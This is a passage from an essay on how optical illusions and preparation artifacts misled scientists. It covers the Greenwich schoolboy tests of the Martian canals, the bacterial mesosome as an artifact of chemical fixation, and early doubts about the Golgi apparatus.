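The boys nearest the drawing could make out many of the small marks as they were. Most of the boys at the back saw none of them. The boys in the middle could tell that something was there but could not separate the details, and they drew the most lines. Real lines would not produce this pattern, because they should be easiest to see from the front.

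The peak of 5.00 comes from only three boys, but the nine at about 23 feet averaged 4.00, which is also more than boys drew at 19 feet or nearer, or at 28 feet or farther. Practice may have raised some of the figures. Sixteen of the 55 drawings came from boys who had already copied the same disc from farther back, and Evans and Maunder found that practice made boys readier to see canals. The figure for 15 feet is odd, since Evans and Maunder considered those boys too close to confuse any details. They may have counted some winding marks that the boys had drawn more or less correctly.

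Measurements of the boys' eyesight fit this explanation. The boys generally missed a single black dot less than about 40 arcseconds across and hardly ever missed one above 50. They could see that a forked marking had two points only if the points were about three times as far apart as the width of the smallest dot they usually noticed. They could therefore detect some small marks that were too close together for them to separate. Even marks too small to see individually could be visible together if they were close enough to each other.

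Green's explanation also received some support. The drawing in experiments 8 and 9 had a lightly shaded area called Meroe Island. Eleven boys drew a line there, where the maps show a canal, and only three drew the shading.

### Agreement between the boys

On the whole, the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the drawing. Together they drew twelve canals that were on the accepted charts of Mars. Three boys also drew the same short line, which does not seem to be on any of Schiaparelli's maps. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after one of the three boys. If three astronomers in different countries had reported this line, it would probably have gone on the maps as a confirmed discovery.

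The boys did not copy from each other, but they made similar errors because they were all looking at the same disc, and their eyes blurred it and joined its marks in much the same way. Such an illusion puts a line in the same place for everyone, so agreement between observers does not show that the line is real. Astronomers looking at the same unresolved markings on Mars could agree for the same reason, even without knowing each other's work, though most did know Schiaparelli's maps.

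The boys' matches with real charts are less impressive than they may seem, because the large dark areas on the disc were in their proper places, some of the winding marks began where a canal begins on the maps, and there were many canals to match. Even without these matches, the boys showed that careful people with good sight and no theory can draw straight lines where none exist. Carelessness was not the cause, since those who copied the broad features most accurately also tended to draw the most canals.

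### A test with real lines

Evans and Maunder based three of the discs on a drawing in Lowell's book. In experiment 6 they included his "oases", the dark spots where canals meet, and only three short, faint canals. All twenty boys drew additional canals. In experiment 12 they included the canals but left out the oases, and ten of the eleven boys drew the canals without difficulty, even from 37 feet. The other boy shaded the whole area.

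The boys drew canals 91% of the time when the disc had lines and 100% of the time when it had spots instead. The likelihood ratio for lines over spots was therefore 0.91, so a drawing of canals gave no reason to prefer lines to spots. It did show that the disc had some kind of small marking, since nobody drew canals on the bare disc of experiment 7. The three faint canals in experiment 6 may have encouraged the boys to draw more, which would make the 100% figure too high for a disc with spots alone.

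Evans and Maunder considered experiment 12 especially important for another reason. A straight line remains visible when it is far narrower than the smallest visible dot. They argued that if Mars had lines like those on Schiaparelli's and Lowell's maps, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy. This is a good argument against lines as dark as those on the test disc, but a weaker one against faint lines. The boys were looking at a still drawing in good light, while astronomers were looking through moving air, so some astronomers might see a very faint line that others could not.

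### Lowell's defence and the French schoolboys

Lowell called this the "small boy theory". He suspected that someone had unintentionally asked the boys leading questions. He also reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion had repeated the experiment with French schoolboys, who drew no lines even when he put rows of spaced dots where the canals should be.

The published instructions are fairly good evidence against the complaint about leading questions, and a teacher's hints would not easily explain why the number of canals rose and fell with distance. Flammarion's result is harder to assess because Lowell did not say how far away the boys sat or how large the dots were. The Greenwich boys often drew no lines either, and in experiment 3, which used a disc with many black dots, eighteen of the twenty drew none. Flammarion's result shows that dots do not always produce the illusion,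 but it does not show that the Greenwich boys were unusually suggestible.

Lowell accepted that people sometimes see false lines at the limit of vision, and said he had found this himself before the Greenwich tests. He argued that experienced observers learn to recognise them, and that in good air the canals were well above the limit, as plain as many of the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum. Some of his logbook entries support this, such as the one for 1 November 1894, when he found the canals as conspicuous as the large dark areas. Many others describe flashes, glimpses and suspicions. If the canals were so plain, Barnard should also have seen them with a larger telescope, whichever kind of eye he had, which makes it difficult to argue that only certain people could see them.

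Photographs didn't depend on anyone's drawing, but they failed to settle the question. From 1905 Lowell's assistant Carl Lampland took pictures of Mars that seemed to show some of the canals, and Schiaparelli congratulated him. But the images were small and grainy, and astronomers disagreed about what was in them. Lowell asked Schiaparelli to judge a later set, and in September 1909 Schiaparelli replied that many of the details did not belong to the planet and seemed to come from the grain of the photographic emulsion and the preparation of the plates.

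*Delusion of the Week!*, an informal page on a University of Texas website, raises another objection. It argues that no optical illusion could produce Lowell's network of very fine lines, and that he drew what he wanted to see. Experiment 13 partly answers this. The disc showed only short wavy lines spreading from the places where Lowell had put oases, with no canals or oases. A boy at 24 feet drew about eighteen canals, and another at about 32 feet drew a fairly accurate copy of Lowell's whole system, oases included. This shows that the eye can make a fine, regular network out of marks that are neither straight nor continuous. The second boy could reproduce Lowell's system because Evans and Maunder had arranged the wavy lines around Lowell's oases, so the result does not explain how Lowell came to put the oases there.

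Expectation matters, as the page says, and Putnam and Sheehan rightly emphasise how much Lowell believed before he looked. Lowell himself wrote in 1895 that people easily see what they expect, and that some recent drawings resembled Schiaparelli's suspiciously closely. Expectation can also reinforce an illusion, since an observer who has memorised a map knows where to look for the next line.

### Lines that begin in the eye

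Joining small marks did not explain everything on the maps. In experiments 8 to 11, for example, only two boys drew a double canal. Andrew Ellicott Douglass, who had tested possible observing sites in Arizona for Lowell and then worked at Flagstaff for years, looked for other causes in the eye. He had drawn many faint canals and believed in them until he noticed that observers disagreed about them and that one person's drawings often disagreed with each other. *Illusions of Vision and the Canals of Mars* (Douglass, 1907) describes several illusions that readers could try for themselves.

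Everyone sees rays around a bright star, because the lens of the eye is not perfectly even. Douglass found that a black spot on a white background has similar dark rays, which people normally don't notice. When he held his head in a certain position at the telescope, some lines on Mars became easier to see, and they ran in the same direction as the two strongest rays in his eye. At a magnification of 240, a ray 16 arcminutes long would cover 4 arcseconds of the planet (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds). When Mars is 16 arcseconds across, that ray would look like a canal more than a thousand miles long. If two dark spots lay along the same ray, a canal would seem to connect them.

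He also found that a black spot viewed from six to eight feet appears to have a faint dark ring around it, about 7 arcminutes from its edge. A similar effect along the edges of a broad dark band would put a lighter stripe down the middle and make the band look double. He thought this explained the wide double canals that Schiaparelli drew in 1881 and 1882. He suggested that other double canals came from a pair of parallel rays in the observer's eye.

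Lowell had argued that optical effects could not explain the doubles. If the telescope were producing the second line, the gap should change with the size of the opening, but it stayed the same when he reduced the opening from 24 inches to 6. His test counts against that explanation, but by the formula above, a 6-inch opening cannot separate lines less than about 0.9 arcseconds apart. Lowell put the two lines of the Phison about 130 miles apart, which is half an arcsecond when Mars is 16 arcseconds across. If he saw a pair that close with the smaller opening, the doubling cannot have come from the planet.

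Douglass proposed two checks. The observer should turn his head by 20 or 30 degrees, since a line that comes from his eye will turn with it, and he should look at each canal at several magnifications. Douglass suspected that observers unknowingly held their heads in one position because their faint canals became disorganised when they moved them. He still believed that the larger canals were real.

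Lowell's observations of Venus are a clearer case of markings that originated in the observer's eye. In 1896 he reduced the opening of his new telescope to steady the image and saw dark spokes running out from a central hub. Other astronomers had seen at most vague shadings, and only his secretary, Wrexie Leonard, drew anything much like the spokes. C-LAB's *Exploding the Myth of “Flagstaff Seeing”* (2008) describes how Douglass tested the telescope on small featureless globes almost a mile away and saw many of Lowell's markings on them. Because the globes were blank, those markings must have come from the air, the telescope or the observer.

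According to Sheehan's *Treading Carefully* (2019), Lowell dismissed Douglass in 1901 for questioning the markings on Mars and especially Venus. Lowell published a retraction of the Venus spokes the next year, but he saw them again in 1903 and decided that they could not possibly be an illusion.

The spokes Lowell saw were probably the shadows of blood vessels in his own retina. The beam of light leaving a telescope's eyepiece is as wide as the telescope's opening divided by the magnification. With a 3-inch opening and a magnification of 150, it is only half a millimetre wide. A beam this narrow can cast sharp shadows of the blood vessels in front of the retina's light-sensitive cells, and these vessels spread out from one point like spokes. People don't usually notice the shadows because the brain suppresses them. According to Strange History (2010), the historians William Sheehan and Thomas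 Dobbins proposed this explanation in a 2003 article. C-LAB also mentions small opacities in the lens of the eye, which would show up in the same narrow beam. Nobody can examine Lowell's eyes now, so it remains uncertain which of these he saw, but Douglass's globes are good evidence that the spokes were not on Venus.

### Meudon and the spacecraft

Eugène Antoniadi had drawn canals himself in the 1890s, when he worked at Flammarion's observatory near Paris. *The controversial pen of Edwin Holmes* (2014) describes how Antoniadi became more doubtful as Lowell and others reported ever more complicated networks. He began observing Mars with the 33-inch telescope at Meudon, also near Paris, on 20 September 1909. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* reports that the view that night was so clear he could hardly believe it, and that he saw no canals. He could hold a great deal of irregular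 natural detail steadily in view. Straight lines appeared only for a fraction of a second at a time, when the image was poor.

This directly tested Maunder's explanation. A real line should become sharper and easier to keep in view as the image improves, while a line made of unresolved marks should break up into those marks, as it did for the Greenwich boys in the front rows. The Meudon lens was only about a third wider than Lowell's, so the steady air probably mattered as much as the size. Antoniadi observed on only nine nights, according to an article that the bookseller Ptak quotes, and he was already a sceptic. But Barnard had described much the same thing fifteen years earlier, with a different telescope on another continent.

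Antoniadi did not think Schiaparelli had imagined the lines. At the position of each line he found a real feature, such as an irregular trail, the ragged edge of a shaded area or an isolated dark spot. Lowell replied that Antoniadi did not know how to observe, and defended the canals until his death in 1916.

A few astronomers went on defending the canals for another half-century. LibreTexts' *A Martian Controversy* quotes Earl Slipher of Lowell's observatory, who wrote in 1962 that the number of canals recorded in photographs should remove all doubt. In July 1965 the American spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past Mars and sent back 22 close-up pictures, which showed a cratered surface like the Moon's and no canals. But the pictures covered only about 1% of the planet, and Clyde Tombaugh, who discovered Pluto, announced that faint markings on seven of them coincided with canals and oases that he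 and others had mapped (Time's *Is There Life on Mars or Earth*). As late as 1970 L. B. Ronca published a schematic map of the canals, which ELTE's *Ronca's canal map of Mars (1970)* reproduces.

Mariner 9 went into orbit around Mars in 1971 and photographed nearly all of it, which made it possible to check the old maps line by line. Carl Sagan and Paul Fox did this for Lowell's canal network in 1975. According to their abstract, available in ELTE's *Canal map of Mars (1975)*, a few canals may correspond to rift valleys, ridges, crater chains or straight surface markings, but the "vast bulk" matched neither the terrain nor the pattern of light and dark.

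That result does not fit very well with the usual explanation, found for example in Drew Ex Machina's *The Best Images of Mars 1909* (2020), that the mind connected isolated dark blotches. If most of Lowell's canals had formed this way, Sagan and Fox should have found blotches or other small markings along most of them. Wind-blown dust changes the pattern of light and dark on Mars, so some markings of Lowell's time may have disappeared before 1971, but probably not enough to account for most of a planet-wide network. Maunder's explanation works better for Schiaparelli's main lines, where Antoniadi did find irregular details. Many of Lowell's finer lines probably had no surface markings beneath them, and Douglass's rays or Lowell's own expectations are more likely causes.

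## The bacterial mesosome and the preparation of cells for the electron microscope

Mesosomes, unlike N-rays and the Martian canals, were easy to see. In electron microscope pictures from many laboratories, they appear as pockets of folded membrane inside bacteria, often where the cell is about to divide. Anyone could measure them in a photograph. Microbiologists first noticed these pockets in 1953, and many came to regard them as organelles, parts of the cell with particular functions. The folds were present in the photographed cells, but most microbiologists now think they formed after the chemicals used to preserve the cells were added.

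### Preparing a bacterium

An electron microscope passes a beam of electrons through a specimen in a vacuum. A living bacterium would lose its water there. It is also too thick for a sharp picture, and its parts scatter electrons about equally. Microscopists therefore preserve the cell, replace its water, slice it and add heavy metals for contrast.

The first step is fixation, which holds the cell's structure in place. *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) describes adding osmium tetroxide to a growing culture to a concentration of 0.1%, waiting half an hour, and then leaving the cells overnight in a 1% solution. Osmium tetroxide reacts strongly with the fatty molecules in membranes and holds them in place. Because osmium is a heavy metal, it also makes them look dark. Some microscopists start instead with glutaraldehyde,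 which links proteins together.

In a widely used procedure that Antoinette Ryter, Eduard Kellenberger and colleagues published in 1958, the microscopist next treats the fixed cells with a uranium salt. The microscopist then replaces the water in them with increasingly concentrated acetone and soaks them in a liquid resin, which hardens. A machine called a microtome cuts the resin into slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. The microscopist stains the slices with salts of uranium and lead before viewing them.

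Freeze-fracture, which Hans Moor and colleagues in Zürich introduced in 1961, does not need the fixative, the acetone or the resin. The microscopist freezes the cells, cracks the frozen block in a vacuum and evaporates platinum onto the broken surface at an angle. The metal forms a thin cast, or replica, which the microscopist cleans of cell remains and then views in the microscope. In a variant called freeze-etching, some of the ice evaporates before the metal is applied, exposing more of the surface. The freezing can be very gentle. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that yeast cells frozen for this purpose could still grow after thawing.

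Freeze-fracture's weakness is that nobody can choose the path of the crack. A crack that reaches a membrane tends to split it between its two layers of fatty molecules, exposing a broad sheet. If the crack goes straight across the membrane instead, it exposes only a thin edge, which is easy to miss.

Frozen-hydrated sections avoid this problem. The microscopist cools the cells so quickly that their water sets like glass without forming crystals, then slices the frozen cells and views the slices cold and unstained. *Electron cryotomography* is a related method for cells thin enough to leave whole. The microscopist tilts the frozen cell in the beam, photographs it at each angle, and uses a computer to combine the pictures into a three-dimensional image. According to *A new view into prokaryotic cell biology*, the cells cool at about 10,000 degrees per second, which takes them from room temperature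 to far below freezing in a few hundredths of a second.

### From peripheral bodies to an organelle

George Chapman and James Hillier published some of the earliest thin sections of bacteria in 1953. In *Bacillus cereus* they saw dense spots, which they called peripheral bodies, close to the new wall that forms across a dividing cell. They suggested that the spots helped build the wall, but their pictures weren't sharp enough to show what the spots were made of. In 1960 P. Fitz-James found a body made of membrane in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* cells and named it the mesosome, from the Greek for "middle body".

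Woutera van Iterson, who headed the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, thought mesosomes were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants. Other researchers proposed that mesosomes took part in secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation or spore formation. According to Higgins and Daneo-Moore, most of these proposals relied on where mesosomes lay and how many there were in cells performing a particular function.

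The most influential idea was that mesosomes help a bacterium separate the copies of its DNA. Animal and plant cells pull their chromosomes apart with a spindle of fibres, but bacteria have no spindle. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, and that after the DNA is copied, new membrane grows between the two attachment points and carries the copies apart. Ryter followed mesosomes through consecutive slices of *Bacillus subtilis* and found them in contact with both the DNA and the cell membrane. In her model, the mesosome attached the DNA to the membrane and split in two, so that each copy of the DNA kept half. *Escherichia coli* had no mesosomes of this kind, so under this model its DNA had to be attached directly to the membrane.

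The microscopic evidence was good by ordinary standards. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found mesosomes in about three-quarters of the slices that passed lengthwise through the middle of a *Streptococcus faecalis* cell. Most were attached to the septum, the partition that grows inward when the cell divides, and the next most common place was one end of the cell. Two fixatives with different chemistry gave similar figures, 78% for glutaraldehyde and 68% for osmium tetroxide. When they fixed cells and then freeze-fractured them, the figures were 72% and, in the best fractures, 65%.

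When the researchers used the antibiotic chloramphenicol to stop cells from making protein, the average area of a mesosome nearly doubled with either fixative. They had argued in 1972 that mesosomes must be real, since their size depended on what the cell was doing. This doesn't follow, because a drug that changes how much membrane a cell has, or how firmly the membrane is held, could also change the size of a fold that forms during fixation.

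The biochemical evidence was much weaker. Nobody had found an enzyme or other substance that clearly occurred only in mesosomes, so it was hard to purify them or test their proposed functions.

### Nanninga changes his mind

Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, initially reported mesosomes. In *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching* (1968), he described their outer membrane as smooth on one side with blunt bumps on the other, unlike the cell membrane. He also fixed some cells in osmium tetroxide before freeze-etching them. Their membranes looked surprisingly well preserved, and he could see the mesosome lying close to the DNA.

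For *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation* (1969), he then freeze-etched cells after each stage of the standard preparation (osmium, uranium salt and acetone). Both surfaces of the cell membrane looked well preserved at every stage, and the membrane fractured as before. The region containing the DNA changed a great deal. In fixed cells it stood out sharply from its surroundings, and its threads were sometimes fine and sometimes badly clumped. Although the cell membrane's surfaces looked normal, parts of it could still have folded inward.

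By 1971 Nanninga had found that young *B. subtilis* cells had only a few mesosomes when he froze them unfixed, but many when he fixed them in osmium tetroxide before freezing. Neither group had been through acetone, resin or the microtome, so those steps could not have caused the difference. He saw two possible explanations. Mesosomes might exist in living cells but be too delicate to survive without fixation, or fixation might produce them by disrupting the cell's handling of its membranes.

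Nanninga writes that his conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility". He ended his 1971 paper by advising "some care" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from fixed material, and says he was softening his real opinion. His director, van Iterson, had reason to resist his findings. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a recollection by another of her doctoral students, says she saw the contact between mesosomes and DNA as support for the Jacob model, while Nanninga was sceptical. Both memoirs were written half a century later by people whose view had prevailed. But the papers from the time support Nanninga's account in one respect, since he had published a detailed description of mesosomes himself and had nothing obvious to gain by undermining it.

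### Counting mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells

Higgins and Daneo-Moore used counts to test Nanninga's suggestion. They grew *S. faecalis*, treated it in various ways, froze and fractured it, and looked for mesosomes in cracks that ran lengthwise through the middle of a cell. They examined at least 50 cells for each treatment, usually from two experiments.

| Treatment before freezing | Cells with a mesosome |
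|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| Spun into a pellet at 37 °C | 2% |
| Poured over ice, then spun | 6% |
| Chilled in an ice bath, then spun | 13% |
| Spun at 37 °C, then 20% glycerol added | 27% |
| Poured over ice and spun, then 20% glycerol added | 50% |
| Fixed in osmium tetroxide | 65% |
| Fixed in glutaraldehyde | 72% |

The 65% figure for osmium is uncertain because it comes from the cleanest fractures. Cells fixed in osmium usually fractured badly, and in most experiments only 8 to 14% of them showed a mesosome. Glutaraldehyde gave more consistent results, so the comparison between 72% and 2% is more reliable.

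Cells that had been treated less generally showed fewer mesosomes. We would expect this if the treatments created mesosomes, but Higgins and Daneo-Moore argued that living cells do have them, and that the crack usually goes straight across them and leaves nothing visible. In their view, fixatives and glycerol made the crack more likely to follow the mesosome's surface. Their explanation is supported by the finding that glycerol made mesosomes visible in unfixed cells, mostly at the septum, as in fixed cells.

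The researchers' own measurements gave this explanation little support. If fixatives and glycerol steer cracks along membranes, they should also do so in the membrane around the cell, but the proportion of cracks running along that membrane rather than across it did not change. The researchers had to add the assumption that the mesosome's membrane behaves differently. This is possible, since an earlier study of another bacterium had found that the two membranes differ in composition.

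They also tested whether cells might grow mesosomes during fixation. They gave the bacteria radioactive ingredients for DNA, RNA and protein, and measured how much the cells had taken up after 30 minutes in fixative. Untreated cells at the same temperature would have added about a quarter to their total. Cells in glutaraldehyde added essentially nothing, and those in osmium tetroxide added little or none. The cells therefore had almost no chance to build a new organelle. But a membrane can fold without growing, and the fixatives did alter the membranes in these experiments. At some concentrations, both made the cells lose part of the radioactive glycerol built into their membranes.

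The glycerol result may also help explain why Nanninga changed his mind. He added 20% glycerol to all his preparations for the 1969 paper to protect the cells from ice crystals. If he did the same in 1968, the glycerol could have caused the mesosomes he described that year.

### Frozen sections

Freeze-fracture could not show which of the two explanations was right, because a mesosome that the crack had crossed would be hard to tell from no mesosome. A slice through an unfixed cell avoids this problem because it contains every membrane in its path. Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues made such slices for *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), using species that included *E. coli*, *B. subtilis* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. They concluded that mesosomes are artifacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation".

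Any mesosomes in the cells should have been at least as easy to see as the cell membrane, because a mesosome is a bundle of such membrane. The slices showed details as small as about 3 nanometres, and the membrane of *S. aureus*, which is 5.5 nanometres thick, was clearly visible. Cutting frozen cells damages them badly, but the damage can be recognised because it always lines up with the direction of the knife.

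Dubochet's group added glucose to protect the cells from ice, and the glucose could have destroyed the mesosomes. However, Higgins and Daneo-Moore had found mesosomes in only 2% of cells frozen with no additive. A defender of the mesosome would have to claim that glucose destroyed it in one laboratory and that the fractures missed it in the other. These errors would be independent, so the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. The earlier agreement between slices and fractures was weaker evidence because both sets of cells had been through the same kind of fixation.

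Fixed cells show the DNA region distinctly, but in the frozen slices of growing cells it was only a vague central area, since it hardly differed in density from its surroundings. Nobody concluded that the DNA was an artifact, because genetics and chemistry had already established that it was there. The mesosome had no such outside support, and low contrast could not explain its absence from the frozen slices, since membranes do show up in them. Fixation had therefore changed the appearance of a real structure and produced a false one in the same cell. *Bacterial TEM*, a later review of microscopy methods, also warns that methods using dehydration and metal stains have failed to preserve some important structures.

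Nanninga credits M. T. Silva and colleagues with extensive microscopic and biochemical experiments that preceded the frozen sections. These experiments, published in 1976, examined how the structure of mesosomes varied after chemical fixation. Philosophers of science still disagree about what persuaded microbiologists.

### How a fixative could fold a membrane

Mesosomes probably appear because chemical fixation is slow. The fixative has to enter the cell and react, and the cell's parts do not all stop moving at once. If the cell loses water in the meantime, its contents shrink while the area of its membrane stays the same. The stiff cell wall keeps the excess membrane from bulging outward, but it can fold inward, and the fixative then makes the fold permanent. Rapid freezing leaves almost no time for such folds to form.

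The best direct evidence for such a process comes from other kinds of cell. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* describes work on endosomes, small membrane-bound compartments, in a human cell line. The endosomes were round and full after rapid freezing. After fixation with aldehydes (the chemical family that includes glutaraldehyde), they had lost volume but kept the same length of membrane, and were irregular, with broad tubes sticking out. The paper's own experiments showed something similar in stacked internal membranes, which were convoluted after chemical fixation but never after rapid freezing under high pressure.

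Loss of water could also account for the mesosomes that appeared in glycerol. Concentrated glycerol draws water out of a cell, at least until some glycerol gets in, so it may have made the folds that Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought it had revealed. But concentrated glucose should draw water out too, and Dubochet's group saw no mesosomes in the glucose-treated cells before fixation. So shrinkage alone may not be enough, and chilling or membrane damage may also play a part.

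The regular position of mesosomes, which had been one of the better reasons for believing in them, still has to be explained. The membrane already turns inward at the septum, so that would be a natural place for spare membrane to collect. An artifact can easily have a regular position if the specimen has a regular shape, much as the Greenwich schoolboys drew their false canals in the same places.

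### Folds in damaged cells

Mesosomes still appear in bacteria that researchers have poisoned. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports an experiment in which *B. subtilis* grew for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, a toxin from a bacterium that lives inside an insect. The treated cells had rough, damaged surfaces and frequently contained folds like mesosomes, and a few were full of them. Such folds were not conspicuous in the untreated cells. Other researchers have reported the same folds in bacteria treated with antibiotics and with small proteins that kill bacteria.

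The toxin must have made a difference, because preparation alone should have produced similar numbers of folds in the treated and untreated cells. It either folded the membrane while the cell was alive or weakened it so that it folded more readily during fixation. Freezing some treated cells without fixing them would help to distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, the folds are a useful sign of membrane damage, though they are poor evidence of an organelle in healthy cells.

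Some researchers still treat the mesosome as a normal part of the cell. Li, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, call mesosomes "unique membranous structures" that should be involved in several fundamental processes, and connect them with hydrogen peroxide. Peroxide damages cells, so this connection would not by itself show that healthy bacteria have mesosomes.

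### The 2026 report on *Delftia*

A more serious challenge came in January 2026, from images of cells prepared without fixative. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) studied two strains of a bacterium from Portuguese drinking water. They froze whole cells in liquid ethane and photographed them from 33 angles. Their 56 three-dimensional images showed the inner membrane folding deep into the cell, and they found such folds in about 35% of the cells.

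These are probably not the structures that Fitz-James named. *B. megaterium*, *B. subtilis* and *S. faecalis* are Gram-positive, with one membrane inside a thick wall. *Delftia* is Gram-negative and has two membranes, with a thin wall and a fluid-filled gap between them. The classic mesosome in *S. faecalis* is a bag of small tubes and bubbles that hangs from the septum by a stalk. The folds in *Delftia* are curved, they widen the gap between the two membranes, and most are at the tips of the cell. The resemblance is fairly loose, although the ends of the cell were the second most common place for mesosomes in *S. faecalis*.

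The folds may be real even if the name is wrong. Some Gram-negative bacteria certainly have folded inner membranes. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, for example, uses them for photosynthesis. Afonso and colleagues also cite *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, in which other researchers saw folds by the same freezing method and linked them to faster metabolism when iron was scarce. Afonso and colleagues thought their own folds were unlikely to be artifacts because they looked alike in both strains, in separate cultures and in different imaging sessions, and because the method used no chemical fixation.

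This rules out osmium and glutaraldehyde, but cells can change shape before they freeze. Afonso and colleagues grew the bacteria overnight on R2A agar, a dilute medium often used for bacteria from drinking water, then moved them into phosphate-buffered saline, which is normally about as salty as blood. Bacteria lose water when they go from a dilute medium into a saltier one. In a Gram-negative cell, the inner membrane can then shrink away from the wall, often at the ends of the cell, and the gap between the membranes widens. Microbiologists call this plasmolysis, and it would look much like what the images show.

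Repeating the cultures does not rule out the saline as the cause, because all of them went through it, much as all of OPERA's neutrino timings went through the same faulty connection. Afonso and colleagues describe no comparison with cells frozen in their growth medium. However, about 65% of the cells had no folds although they had been in the saline too, and it is not obvious that plasmolysis would produce the narrow bridges between some of the folds. The saline is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it produced the folds.

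It would not be hard to test whether the saline causes the folds by freezing the bacteria straight from their broth. *Peptidoglycan-Binding Anchor Is a Pseudomonas aeruginosa OmpA Family Lipoprotein* describes doing this with another Gram-negative species, by filling small metal carriers with the culture and freezing them under high pressure. If about a third of *Delftia* cells frozen this way still had folds, the saline could not be the cause. If the folds became more common as the saline got stronger, it probably would be. Afonso and colleagues suggest that the folds may help the cell to take up iron or to cope when iron is scarce, which could be tested by growing the bacteria with different amounts of iron and freezing them directly.

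## The Golgi apparatus, a real organelle suspected of being a staining artifact

The Golgi apparatus is a stack of flattened membrane sacs, usually near the nucleus, where animal and plant cells modify proteins and pack them for export. Camillo Golgi, a pathologist at the University of Pavia, reported it in 1898. For over fifty years, many biologists suspected that his stain had created the structure, because it often failed to appear and its shape varied. Biologists at first had less obvious grounds to doubt the mesosome, which appeared regularly in fixed bacteria.

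### The silver stain

Golgi developed his stain, the "black reaction", in 1873. He hardened blocks of nervous tissue in potassium dichromate and soaked them in silver nitrate, and black silver chromate filled some of the cells. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) reports that the stain usually blackens only 1 to 5% of nerve cells, apparently at random, and that nobody knows why. Because the other cells stay clear, a microscopist can follow one cell through all its branches.

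In 1897 Golgi was using a version of the stain that began with osmium and dichromate and left a lighter deposit of metal. In some cells he saw a network of threads, separate from both the nucleus and the outer membrane. At first he could not produce it reliably. Emilio Veratti, in his laboratory, found it in the cells of another nerve, and Golgi then obtained it consistently in the large Purkinje cells of a barn owl's brain. In April 1898 he described to Pavia's medical society "a fine and elegant network within the cell body". His students soon found similar networks in the adrenal gland, pancreas, thyroid and ovary.

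### Reasons for doubt

The stain was so unreliable that histologists elsewhere joked that it worked in Pavia because of the "water of Pavia". Golgi's Spanish rival, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, recalled seeing the network in a rabbit's brain in 1891 or 1892, using a gold salt. He could not repeat the result and decided not to publish it. Mazzarello and colleagues are not sure that he saw the same structure, but if he did, his caution kept him from reporting a real discovery.

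An unreliable stain can still be good evidence if it shows the same thing whenever it works, but Golgi's network varied with the species, the type of cell, the animal's age and the staining recipe. *The Golgi Apparatus in Neurons and Epithelial Cells of the Common Limpet* (Lacy, 1957) lists ten theories about its form in the nerve cells of molluscs alone. Some microscopists thought it consisted of rods or threads. Others thought the metal in the stain had coated something else. Maurice Parat said it was droplets that took up the dye neutral red, while O. L. Thomas, who studied one of the same genera of snail, said it was mitochondria.

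Golgi wrongly believed that nerve cells joined into one continuous net, an illusion produced by overlapping fibres in his stained slices. Anyone who knew this had reason to be wary of a second network seen with the same stain.

Most microscopists could not see the apparatus in living cells. Its defenders argued that it bent light by the same amount as its surroundings and so would be invisible in an ordinary microscope. Saul Wischnitzer tested this with a phase-contrast microscope, which turns very small differences in how much light bends into differences in brightness. In *An Investigation of the Golgi Apparatus*, he examined five kinds of cell from white mice and saw no network in the first few minutes after removing them. Two hours later, the liver cells had a network of channels beside the nucleus. He wrote that he would have taken it for Golgi's network if he had not known that it came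 from changes after death.

The liver cells are good evidence that a dying cell can produce a similar network. The failure to see one in fresh cells is weaker evidence that they lack one, because Wischnitzer also noted that the nuclei of pancreas cells became visible only after 5 to 10 minutes. Those nuclei were present from the start, so a Golgi apparatus could also have been present in fresh cells without being visible under his microscope.

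### Networks made with alcohol

Several biologists proposed ways that preparing a specimen could create the network. C. E. Walker and M. Allen produced Golgi-like structures artificially in 1927 and suspected they came from phospholipids, the fatty molecules that make up most of a membrane. John Baker at Oxford thought fixation and staining turned separate fatty droplets, which he called lipochondria, into a network. Felix and Dalton (1952), in *'Lipochondria' and the Golgi Substance in Epithelial Cells of the Epididymis*, attribute the same view to Thomas, who thought mitochondria were also involved.

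George Palade and Albert Claude made the best-known case for an artifact in 1949. According to Falchetti, Lupi and Ottini (2007), in *Dalla biologia cellulare alla biologia molecolare*, Palade and Claude produced typical networks in various cells with 40 to 55% ethanol. They concluded that the Golgi apparatus was probably one or more myelin figures, the layered tubes and coils that phospholipids form when they take up water. On this view, preparing the cell released or rearranged its lipids, and the metal then stained the figures they formed. Palade and Claude also found that changing the acidity produced different figures, which could explain why the network's shape depended on the preparation method.

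Their experiment gave reason to expect stained networks even in cells without a Golgi apparatus. If ordinary preparation can make a network from a cell's lipids, a stained network is little evidence of an organelle. But the experiment did not show that living cells lacked the apparatus, because the ethanol could have been distorting a real one.

Wischnitzer's own view was close to this. He thought living cells had a fatty substance near the nucleus, in particles too fine to see, and that the usual methods distorted it into a network. He called the network an artifact because it misrepresented the living cell. Baker went further, arguing that there was no Golgi apparatus to distort and that the metal could settle on several unrelated objects. A clear picture of the metal's position could refute Baker, but refuting Palade and Claude also required evidence from cells that had not been through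 the suspect preparation.

### The electron micrographs

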